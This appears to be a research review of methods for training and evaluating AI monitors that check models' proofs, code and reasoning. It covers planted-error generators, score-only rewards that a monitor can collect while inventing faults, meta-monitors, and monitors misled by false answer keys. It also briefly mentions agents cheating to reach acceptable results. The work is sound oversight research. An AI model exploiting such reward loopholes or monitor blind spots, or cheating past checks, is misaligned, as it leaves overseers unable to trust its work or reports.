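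The ability to recognise planted errors can transfer very poorly to natural ones. In a small experiment reported in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and simple Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they replaced some correct steps with wrong ones, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on natural errors made by models trained only on correct solutions. One model recognised 94% of the planted errors in Sudoku but 8% of the natural ones. Another recognised 83% of the planted errors in multiplication but 20% of the natural ones.

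For multiplication, the planting program could exactly reproduce more than 95% of a sample of natural errors, so planting the wrong kinds of error probably doesn't explain the result. Wu and colleagues conclude that context matters, because a model tends to go wrong at particular points and the planted errors appeared at random ones. The models were also continuing solutions from near-copies of themselves, so they may have shared the weaknesses behind the copies' wrong steps. A separate monitor might do better. The result still means that giving a planted error realistic content doesn't necessarily make it realistic.

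Code review also shows a gap between planted and real bugs, though its size is uncertain. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five models on 100 planted bugs and 50 real bug-fix changes from open-source projects. They measured F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes.

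The second score is probably too low because of how the real bugs were labelled. A program marked the lines that each fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, but many fixes also included reformatting and other unrelated edits. On a separate set of 50 real changes, where people had chosen the problems worth reporting, the same model scored 0.364, which is still less than half its score on planted bugs. One of the researchers works for a company that makes code-review software.

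Kumar and colleagues found that the length of the change was the best predictor of failure. The median change was 5 lines long for planted bugs and 117 for real ones. Because nearly all the short changes contained planted bugs and most of the long ones contained real bugs, the study can't show whether the models did worse on real bugs or on long changes.

Length matters partly because a natural error can be spread across a program without any single line being wrong. CriticGPT's training did not prepare it for such errors. Each of its comments was attached to a quoted passage, and OpenAI describes errors spread over many parts of an answer as a problem for future work.

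Omissions are an extreme case, since there is no passage to quote. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important text, and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors. The systems all missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all measures and participant exclusions. Without it, a careful reader should ask whether the authors left out inconvenient results, but none of the systems flagged this possibility.

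Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the systems that found more of the planted errors generally made more comments. The weakest system found 30 errors and made 125 comments, while the strongest made 512. With less reasoning, however, the strongest system's model made more comments (704) but found fewer errors (66). Nobody knows how closely the planted errors match the ones psychologists make.

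### Using models to plant the errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the errors, since a model's deliberate mistakes might resemble its natural ones more than a contractor's do. Using models would also be much cheaper. But a model may be wrong about whether what it planted is an error, so the method needs another source of ground truth.

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to plant errors in mathematical solutions and check their effect. One model, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step to make it wrong. Another model, the solver, then tries to finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The researchers keep the altered step as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. This identifies errors by their effect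 on the final answer, so nobody has to define a reasoning error. The method requires problems with checkable answers, and it leaves out any error that the solver sometimes recovers from.

The generator earns a reward when the monitor misses its planted error, and the monitor earns one when it catches the error. After two rounds of this training, the monitor's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a set of natural errors labelled by people. On another set, DeltaBench, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but the share of wrong steps that the monitor caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy still rose because the monitor raised fewer false alarms, with the share of correct steps it flagged falling from about 54% to 32%.

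The errors also had to be hard enough to detect. When the generator fooled the monitor only 13% of the time, training on its errors reduced the monitor's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers got the 77.7% result by pairing the generator with an earlier, weaker monitor, which it fooled about a third of the time. OpenAI similarly asked contractors to plant bugs that the existing critic sometimes missed.

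A model can also produce errors by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 either to plant a bug in a software project or to add a feature without breaking anything. If a new feature made an existing test fail, the researchers kept the result as a bug. The accidental bugs were closer in type to those in human-written code and were harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones.

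The accidental bugs came from changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate ones. This makes them a promising source of errors spread across several files, although the count includes every file changed for the new feature, and the fault itself may be in one place. The accidental bugs were also better training data for models that repair code, but whether they would produce better monitors is untested. Unlike with a planted bug, nobody knows from the start what is wrong. A failing test has to reveal the problem, so the method can only collect errors that existing tests catch.

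Another approach starts from errors that people made. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so it learns to turn corrected code into faulty code. The resulting bugs should look natural, but the training examples come only from bugs that developers noticed and fixed. *Sphinx* (2026) applies a related idea to monitors. It compares code that developers accepted with an artificially modified version and uses the differences to write review comments for training.

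Errors written by models may also be the easiest for models to notice. Nguyen and colleagues had one model write errors into research papers from eight fields and another filter out the unconvincing ones. The best reviewing system caught 71.6% of the errors that remained. The researchers checked a sample of 40 by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, five to be ambiguous and two not to be errors. But they warn that the models that wrote and filtered the errors may favor the same kinds of mistakes that the reviewing models look for. If so, the 71.6% overstates how well the system would find the errors that matter most to experts.

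## Training a monitor from grades, partial labels or consistency

People who plant an error know exactly where it is, but planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. Researchers can instead train a monitor on natural mistakes using one of three weaker signals, none of which requires a definition of the error. An expert can grade a whole piece of work without listing its faults. A specialist can rule out answers within a narrow field. An algorithm can search for the set of verdicts that is most coherent according to a model.

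### Grades for whole proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a monitor to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose. Lean cannot check such proofs. Comparing final answers with a key does not help either, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and many proofs have no final answer.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. For each of these proofs, the monitor wrote an analysis of any faults and gave its own score. Provided that the response had the right format, it earned

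$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the monitor's.

This reward depends only on the score, so a monitor can receive the full reward for a wrong analysis. Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by $x - y$ without ruling out $x = y$, and the expert scores it 0. An analysis that identifies this error and gives a score of 0 receives a reward of 1. So does an analysis that misses the error but gives a score of 0 for a supposedly missing case that the proof in fact covers. An analysis that identifies the error but treats it as minor, with a score of 0.5, receives a reward of 0.5, half as much as the analysis that missed it.

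The loophole exists only for flawed proofs. When the expert's score is 1, a monitor that reports a nonexistent fault and lowers its own score for the proof loses reward. But an expert score of 0 indicates only that the proof contains a fatal fault, not where it is.

Models that check other models' work often reach the right verdict but give wrong or incomplete reasons for it. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the errors in 888 proofs written by models, and other models were then tested on judging the same proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to agree with the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore lacked an adequate reason. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 percentage points. This overstates how often the models made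 up a fault, because some of their reasons were incomplete rather than invented.

### Grading the analysis as well

To close the loophole, DeepSeek trained a *meta-monitor*, a model that checks a monitor's findings. Experts graded a set of the monitor's analyses, and the meta-monitor learned to predict their grades. An analysis gets 0 if every fault it names is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the faults hold up and the score fits them. The researchers then retrained the monitor with the product of the rewards:

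$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

For the proof with the faulty division, a meta-monitor that followed these rules would produce the following rewards.

| Monitor's analysis | Monitor's score | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the division error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a missing case | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the division error and invents a missing case | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
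| Finds the division error but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging the two rewards would still have given the case with invented faults 0.5, but multiplying them gives it 0. The last row shows a limit of the meta-monitor, which is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious ones. It therefore penalises invented faults, and only the score reward penalises missed ones. A smaller gap remains, because a monitor that finds only one of two fatal errors still earns the full reward.

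With the meta-monitor in training, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. This is consistent with the monitor reaching the same verdicts but learning to give better reasons for them. But because the meta-monitor both supplied the training reward and measured the improvement, some of the rise may come from the monitor learning what the meta-monitor accepts.

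Kong and colleagues trained a monitor with a more demanding meta-monitor, which compares each of the monitor's analyses with an expert's account of the errors, so it can also penalise omissions. The comparison required about 2,000 detailed expert annotations. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, which could have taught the monitor to reject too many proofs, so the researchers added about 1,200 repaired proofs as examples of correct work.

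Another way to close the loophole is to turn a verdict on a whole solution into labels for each proposed error. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, did this for OSVerify's validator, which decides whether each proposed error is real and serious. If a solution was correct, they labelled every proposed error as false, because none could invalidate the solution. If a solution was wrong, they gave an untrained validator the reference answer and asked it about each proposed error five times. They kept an error as real if the validator judged it serious at least three times, and discarded the rest.

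The researchers then measured recall with the false-alarm rate capped at 5%. Training the validator, which ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, raised recall from 70.4% to 89.6% on one set of competition problems. On research-level problems, recall rose only from 58.0% to 62.3%, and on a third set it fell slightly, from 84.7% to 83.2%.

Even without this training, the model did better when it judged one proposed error at a time than when it judged a whole solution. Nie and colleagues found that it rated a randomly chosen bad case as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one 90% of the time for individual proposed errors and 68% of the time for whole solutions.

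### Replacing the graders

DeepSeek also used its monitor to train the model that wrote the proofs. As that model improved, its errors became subtler and grading took the experts longer. The researchers first gave the experts several of the monitor's analyses with each proof. Grades could then also reflect errors that the experts had overlooked but could confirm.

The researchers then automated the labelling:

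1. The monitor writes $n$ separate analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-monitor judges each analysis that reports a fault $m$ times, and the majority verdict counts.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human grading. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels matched expert judgement well.

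Repeating the analysis helps when a monitor catches an error only some of the time. If each analysis has a 20% chance of catching a particular error, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 analyses catches it is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. But if the monitor never recognises the step as an error, all 16 analyses will miss it. The proof then gets a score of 1, and the next version of the monitor learns from that label to accept the faulty step. Real errors probably fall between these extremes, since repeated attempts by one model tend to miss the same errors.

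The final model both wrote proofs and checked them. On the hardest contest problems, it first wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

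The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and when the model failed to solve a problem, it usually found the real faults in its own proof. These results are better evidence for the monitor than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because people graded the proofs. But the three contests had only 24 problems in total, and the scores reflect the whole system's ability to write proofs as well as check them, so they do not establish the monitor's recall or false-alarm rate.

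Grades can teach a monitor to find three of the four kinds of error. It can learn to find recognisable errors because the expert notices them while grading, and confirmable errors if the expert sees the monitor's analyses before grading. It could also learn to find rule-checkable errors, though a program would be more reliable. It cannot learn to find unconfirmable errors from grades, because no grader could know to lower the score for them.

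### Partial labels from specialists

Grading requires someone who can judge the whole answer. When a question spans several fields, there may be no such person, but specialists may still be able to rule out some answers. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may be sure that the cause is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements.

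Their method applies to questions with $K$ possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" only rules out one wrong answer.

If a model avoids the ruled-out answer, it may still be wrong. But because the choice of specialist is random, the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the $K - 1$ wrong ones. A wrong answer from the model therefore matches it with probability $1/(K-1)$, and a correct answer never does. If $A$ is the model's accuracy and $q$ is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer, then

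$$1 - q = \frac{1 - A}{K - 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = (K-1)q - (K-2).$$

Suppose a model diagnoses patients whose illnesses fall into four fields, and in 300 cases a randomly chosen specialist has ruled out one field. The model chose the ruled-out field in 20 of those cases, so $q = 280/300$ and its estimated accuracy is $3 \times 0.933 - 2$, or 80%. About 60 of the 300 diagnoses are therefore wrong. The specialists identified 20 of these errors but not the other 40.

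The estimate is also less precise than one from full labels. Its variance with $n$ partial labels is $(A + K - 2)(1 - A)/n$, which gives a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points in this example, compared with 2.3 points for 300 full labels. Matching the precision of full labels takes $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many partial ones, which here means 1,050 instead of 300. The number needed rises steeply when there are many options and the model is often wrong. In one test by Yin and colleagues, a model sorted financial reports into 16 industries with an accuracy of about 20%. At that accuracy, replacing each full label would take about 71 partial ones.

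On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a model's accuracy estimated from partial labels averaged 77.0%, close to the 78.0% measured with all the full labels. However, the average came from three runs of 300 labels each, whose results had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining partial labels with some full ones, and giving more weight to the more precise estimate, produced much steadier results.

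No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the partial labels from known answers, so the results confirm the arithmetic but do not test whether specialists can supply reliable labels. Even a few wrong labels could distort the accuracy estimate. If specialists wrongly answered "no" to one in ten of the cases that belong to their field, only about 3% of the rulings in the diagnosis example would be wrong, but the estimated accuracy would drop from 80% to about 73%. This is because the formula multiplies every apparent error by three, including those that are really specialists' mistakes.

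Yin and colleagues also used partial labels to compare designs for a question-answering agent in an automated search. The resulting agents did better than hand-designed ones on three sets of questions.

The method could suit a monitor that has to locate a fault, although these agents were not monitors. One of the researchers' examples is a software failure with an unknown cause, where each engineer can confirm only that the bug did not come from their own component. If a monitor identifies one component as the cause, the engineers' answers would be enough to estimate how often the monitor is right.

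Partial labels therefore suit errors that a group of specialists could rule out together, even though none of them could judge the whole answer alone. The labels are better for measuring a monitor or choosing among several monitors than for teaching one about particular errors, because most of the errors remain unidentified. They do not work for errors outside every specialist's knowledge, or for open-ended work that nobody can turn into a list of possible answers.

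### Consistency between a model's own verdicts

A language model learns a good deal about correctness and honesty from the text it first trains on. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to turn that knowledge into a monitor without any human labels. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels statements such as "this solution is correct" as true or false and searches for the set of labels that fit together best. It scores a labelled set $D$ as

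$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled statements}) - I(D).$$

The sum is large when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from its statement $x_i$ and the other labels. $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers illustrate the score with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
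- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The first two statements contradict each other, and so do the last two. Labelling all four as true might make the labels easy to predict, but would create two contradictions. Labels that favour both honesty and cheating on tests would avoid contradiction, but neither label would help the model predict the other. The labels "false, true, false, true" are consistent and match the model's concept of harmlessness, so they score highest.

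A realistic dataset has far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few statements, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another statement and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it looks for the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
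4. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it usually rejects the change, and it becomes stricter as the search goes on.

The search can correct early mistakes by going back and relabeling statements. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

The resulting model correctly judged 77.0% of solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for a model trained on the true labels. A harder test used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which author was more likely to be the man. The researchers chose this task because models are much better at it than people. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test pairs, and only 53.8% of their labels on the training pairs were correct. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on the true labels.

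This result matters for monitoring because the annotators could not have supplied good labels, and nobody could have shown them a passage that settled the question, so a wrong answer was an unconfirmable error for them. The researchers could measure accuracy only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Later work supports the result but casts doubt on the algorithm. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran ICM's published code and found that the accuracy of its labels rose and then fell, so someone without true labels would not have known when to stop. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then drifted down to 60%. On another task, comparing answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, it reached about 75% and then dropped to 46%.

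However, Shrivastava and colleagues found that a simpler method did as well on the blog posts as showing the model examples with true labels. The method collects the model's verdicts, makes them consistent, and uses them as examples in the next round. They also found that much of the ability was available without examples, since the model already scored about 75% when simply asked for verdicts, ten points more than Wen and colleagues had reported.

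### When the model finds a different pattern

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The model had to judge which poem was better, and the right answer was always the one with "sun" in it. ICM did no better than guessing. The preference for sun poems was not *salient* to the model, meaning that it played no part in how the model judged poems, so making the labels coherent could not reveal it.

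A text search would have solved this task perfectly, so consistency can fail on an error that a simple rule would catch, even though it can succeed on a judgement that people find very hard. It works when the model already has the relevant concept and associates it with the question, regardless of how hard the error is for people. Consistency may miss an organisation's own standards for acceptable work for the same reason it missed the preference for the sun.

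A more worrying failure occurs when the model finds a coherent pattern that people did not intend. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods, though not ICM, and probes trained on an easy task with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

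The methods also did poorly when errors were rare. The researchers trained monitors to spot malicious sequences of computer commands, using unlabelled examples, at least 99% of which were safe. None of the methods that learned from these examples ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained only on the easy task did so 87% of the time with a larger model but 67% with a smaller one. Monitors often have to find rare errors, because a good model's output contains few of them.

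The methods were also overconfident. When the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. The tests used models from 2024, and newer models may do better. But Canavan and colleagues point out that people would use such methods where they have no true labels, so a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

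### Learning from a weaker teacher

An earlier form of the idea, *weak-to-strong generalisation*, uses imperfect labels instead of none. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. They hoped that the strong model would learn the concept behind the labels without copying the weak model's mistakes. The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

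$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained student's accuracy} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with true labels} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with true labels, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues later tested the idea in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to judge which of two chat responses was better. The best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97. One of their methods, which recovered 0.93, combined the teacher's labels with consistency. It searched the strong model's activations for a pattern that gave opposite verdicts on contradictory statements, and gave more weight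 to the teacher's labels where they agreed with that pattern.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another method the researchers tried worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers adapted one of the agents' other leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training data, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the scores came from true labels, so their 0.97 is weaker evidence for tasks without true labels.

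### What each signal assumes

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more prone to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. Grades, partial labels and consistency each replace some of that evidence with an assumption that training does not check.

Training on grades assumes that the graders caught every error that should have affected the score. When an expert gives full marks to a proof with a hidden gap, the monitor loses reward for pointing out the gap. The meta-monitor does not correct this, because a monitor that approves the proof matches the expert's grade and reports no faults, so it earns the full reward.

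Using partial labels means assuming that the list of options contains exactly one correct answer, that specialists know the limits of their own fields, and that the specialist is chosen at random. Most organisations don't choose this way. A hospital, for example, would normally send a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist. If specialists mostly see cases that look like theirs, the answers they rule out will mostly be plausible ones, which are also the wrong answers a model is most likely to give. The formula would then underestimate the model's accuracy.

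Training a monitor on consistency assumes that the property people care about is the one the model can most easily apply coherently. Shrivastava and colleagues note that this may not hold when a mistaken human belief is salient and consistent. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of the same misconception can predict each label from the others as well as if the misconception were true. This makes consistency hardest to rely on for unconfirmable errors, even though it is the only one of the three signals that might help a monitor find them when no specialist can judge any part of the work.

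## Testing whether a monitor's findings are real

Every training signal rests on assumptions, so a trained monitor still needs testing. An obvious test is to run the monitor on work containing errors that people have already found and count how many of them it flags. This doesn't measure how well the monitor finds errors that people overlooked, because it counts only errors that people already know about.

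A test that scores monitors only on known errors can rank two of them in the wrong order. Suppose a codebase contains 100 errors and people have found 60 of them. One monitor flags 54 of the known errors and nothing else. Another flags 48 of the known errors and 24 that nobody knew about. The first monitor has higher recall on the known errors (90% against 80%), but the second has higher recall on all 100 (72% against 54%). If the graders also count every flag outside their list as a false alarm, they will put the second monitor's precision at 67%, although all of its flags are correct.

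### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI met this problem when it built a code reviewer into its coding agent, Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. CriticGPT, for example, handled simpler tasks and was not suitable for everyday use. The new reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved the results further. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company.

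Trębacz and colleagues tested how much computation an AI code reviewer needs, using problems that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. However, the test set contained only errors that the earlier model could find and a person could verify. The researchers acknowledge that the test therefore cannot show whether any new problems the reviewer finds with more computation are real.

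Someone then has to judge the new findings, which is difficult even for experts. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that very experienced software engineers hired for this work found it very hard to assess comments on code they had not written and did not maintain. People who wrote the code can struggle too. Trębacz had several times believed that a comment on some old code was wrong, and found out only after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right.

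OpenAI therefore also tracks what developers do with the comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests that people wrote.

An edit shows that the author acted on a comment, but not that the comment was right. Authors often make these edits with Codex's help, so some may pass a comment straight to the model without checking it. Others may accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than working out whether it is necessary. An author may also ignore a correct comment after misjudging it, as Trębacz nearly did, or put off the fix. The share of comments that lead to an edit could therefore be higher or lower than the reviewer's precision. If a comment led to an input that makes the program fail, that would be better evidence, because the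 failure does not depend on anyone's opinion.

The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less accurate on code from Codex, or developers may find it harder to confirm a real fault in code they did not write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on code from Codex and code from people, though they acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests may differ in other ways. Their test on known problems is more concerning, because the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the problems in Codex's code than in people's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as they reduced its computation.

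Edits also don't show which bugs the reviewer missed, and missed bugs become more dangerous when people rely on the reviewer too much. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz said in the talk that OpenAI had already begun to see this. OpenAI monitors the risk by counting how often code needs a bug fix after developers have merged it into the main project, and it has seen fewer such cases. A bug is counted only after someone notices it, so the drop could mean that the reviewer is catching more bugs or that developers who trust clean reviews have stopped looking.

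### When a finding is worth showing

OpenAI chose to accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to bypass a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues express the aim as a formula for the value of a comment:

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the comment is right, $S$ is what a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of checking it, and $F$ is the further cost of a false alarm. A comment is worth showing if this value is above zero, which is the case when

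$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}.$$

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. A comment is worth showing if its chance of being right is above 15/70, or about 21%. That threshold falls to about 2.5% for a bug that would take ten hours to sort out later, and rises to 75% for one that would take ten minutes. A comment that saves less time than it takes to check is not worth showing even when it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

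The threshold applies to each comment separately. Even if half of a reviewer's comments are right, many of them may have only a 5% chance of being right, and dropping those would save developers time.

Whether a monitor's comment is worth checking depends as much on how long the check takes as on how likely the comment is to be right. If checking takes an hour, as it did for Trębacz, and a correct comment saves an hour, the comment must have a 100% chance of being right for the check to break even. Evidence such as a failing test makes a comment quicker to check, so a monitor that supplies it can be wrong more often than one that offers only an argument and still save time.

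The formula assumes that whoever checks a comment will reach the right verdict. If they don't, they may ignore a real bug or change correct code, which can make the system worse. The formula also requires $p$, which people can estimate only by testing the monitor on findings they can verify.

### Checking the argument or checking the answer

Researchers often test monitors on problems with known answers and give the monitor those answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether having the answer helps a monitor check the reasoning or only the conclusion. They used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions with no planted errors.

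For each solution, the researchers recorded whether the final answer was right and which step contained the first false claim. A model could abandon an approach without penalty, but a false statement made along the way counted as an error. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237 and defended its labels against criticism from GPT-5.5. The lead author then resolved the disagreements without knowing which labels came from the physicists and which from the models.

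The physicists and the models agreed on 96% of final answers, and they agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained any error. When both named a first wrong step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. Where an error occurs is therefore much less certain than whether an answer is correct. The researchers also found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, and they used corrected answers in the tests that followed.

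In the final labels, 130 solutions were correct throughout, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained an error. Those 24 are the most informative, because a monitor cannot find the error by looking at the answer. One question listed three quantities that describe a violin and asked, among other things, whether the last one goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model answered "down", but it argued about an amplitude, and the last quantity was a resonance frequency. The answer happened to be right because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency too.

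Eight models acted as monitors, with and without the correct answer. Each was scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall (the share of flawed solutions it flagged) and the share of correct solutions it left unflagged. Giving the monitors the answer raised their mean score from 64% to 80%. The increase in recall came entirely from solutions with wrong answers, where recall rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, recall fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. A program that only compared final answers with the key would have scored 89%, higher than the average monitor given the answer.

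The researchers then told the monitors that a wrong answer was correct. When this false answer matched the one in a flawed solution, the monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had found the exact location of the first error. When given the false answer, the same monitor approved the solution in 98 of those cases.

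Giving the monitor a false answer that contradicted a correct solution raised the flag rate by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the solution instead of its conclusion. According to the study's labels, those steps were sound and the monitor had invented the faults. Stronger monitors were also misled. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when it was given no answer, but only 19% when it was given a false answer that matched the solution's.

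A monitor can reasonably give weight to an answer it has been told is correct. But monitors rarely have such an answer in ordinary use, so a test that supplies one will overstate how well they check reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing monitors without the answer, and reporting recall separately for flawed solutions with correct answers.

The 24 solutions provide limited evidence about how often monitors miss serious faults, because the argument for the answer failed in only two of them. The other 22 contained errors that the model later repaired, errors on side issues, or slips that did not affect the result, and missing these would usually do little harm. But when an agent cheats to reach an acceptable result, the fault is also in the process, not the output, and a monitor that mostly checks conclusions would approve the work.

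### Testing against expert opinion

Research proposals have no answer key, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced researchers as ground truth to test whether models can judge which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

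At first, the researchers agreed with other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The final test contains 92 pairs from these high-confidence judgements, and in each pair the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points.

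Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agree with the labels in the final test 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they simulated a second opinion by comparing one score for each proposal, taken from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. For 50 pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

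The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues found that nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing, which is roughly 40% to 60% for 92 pairs. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to.

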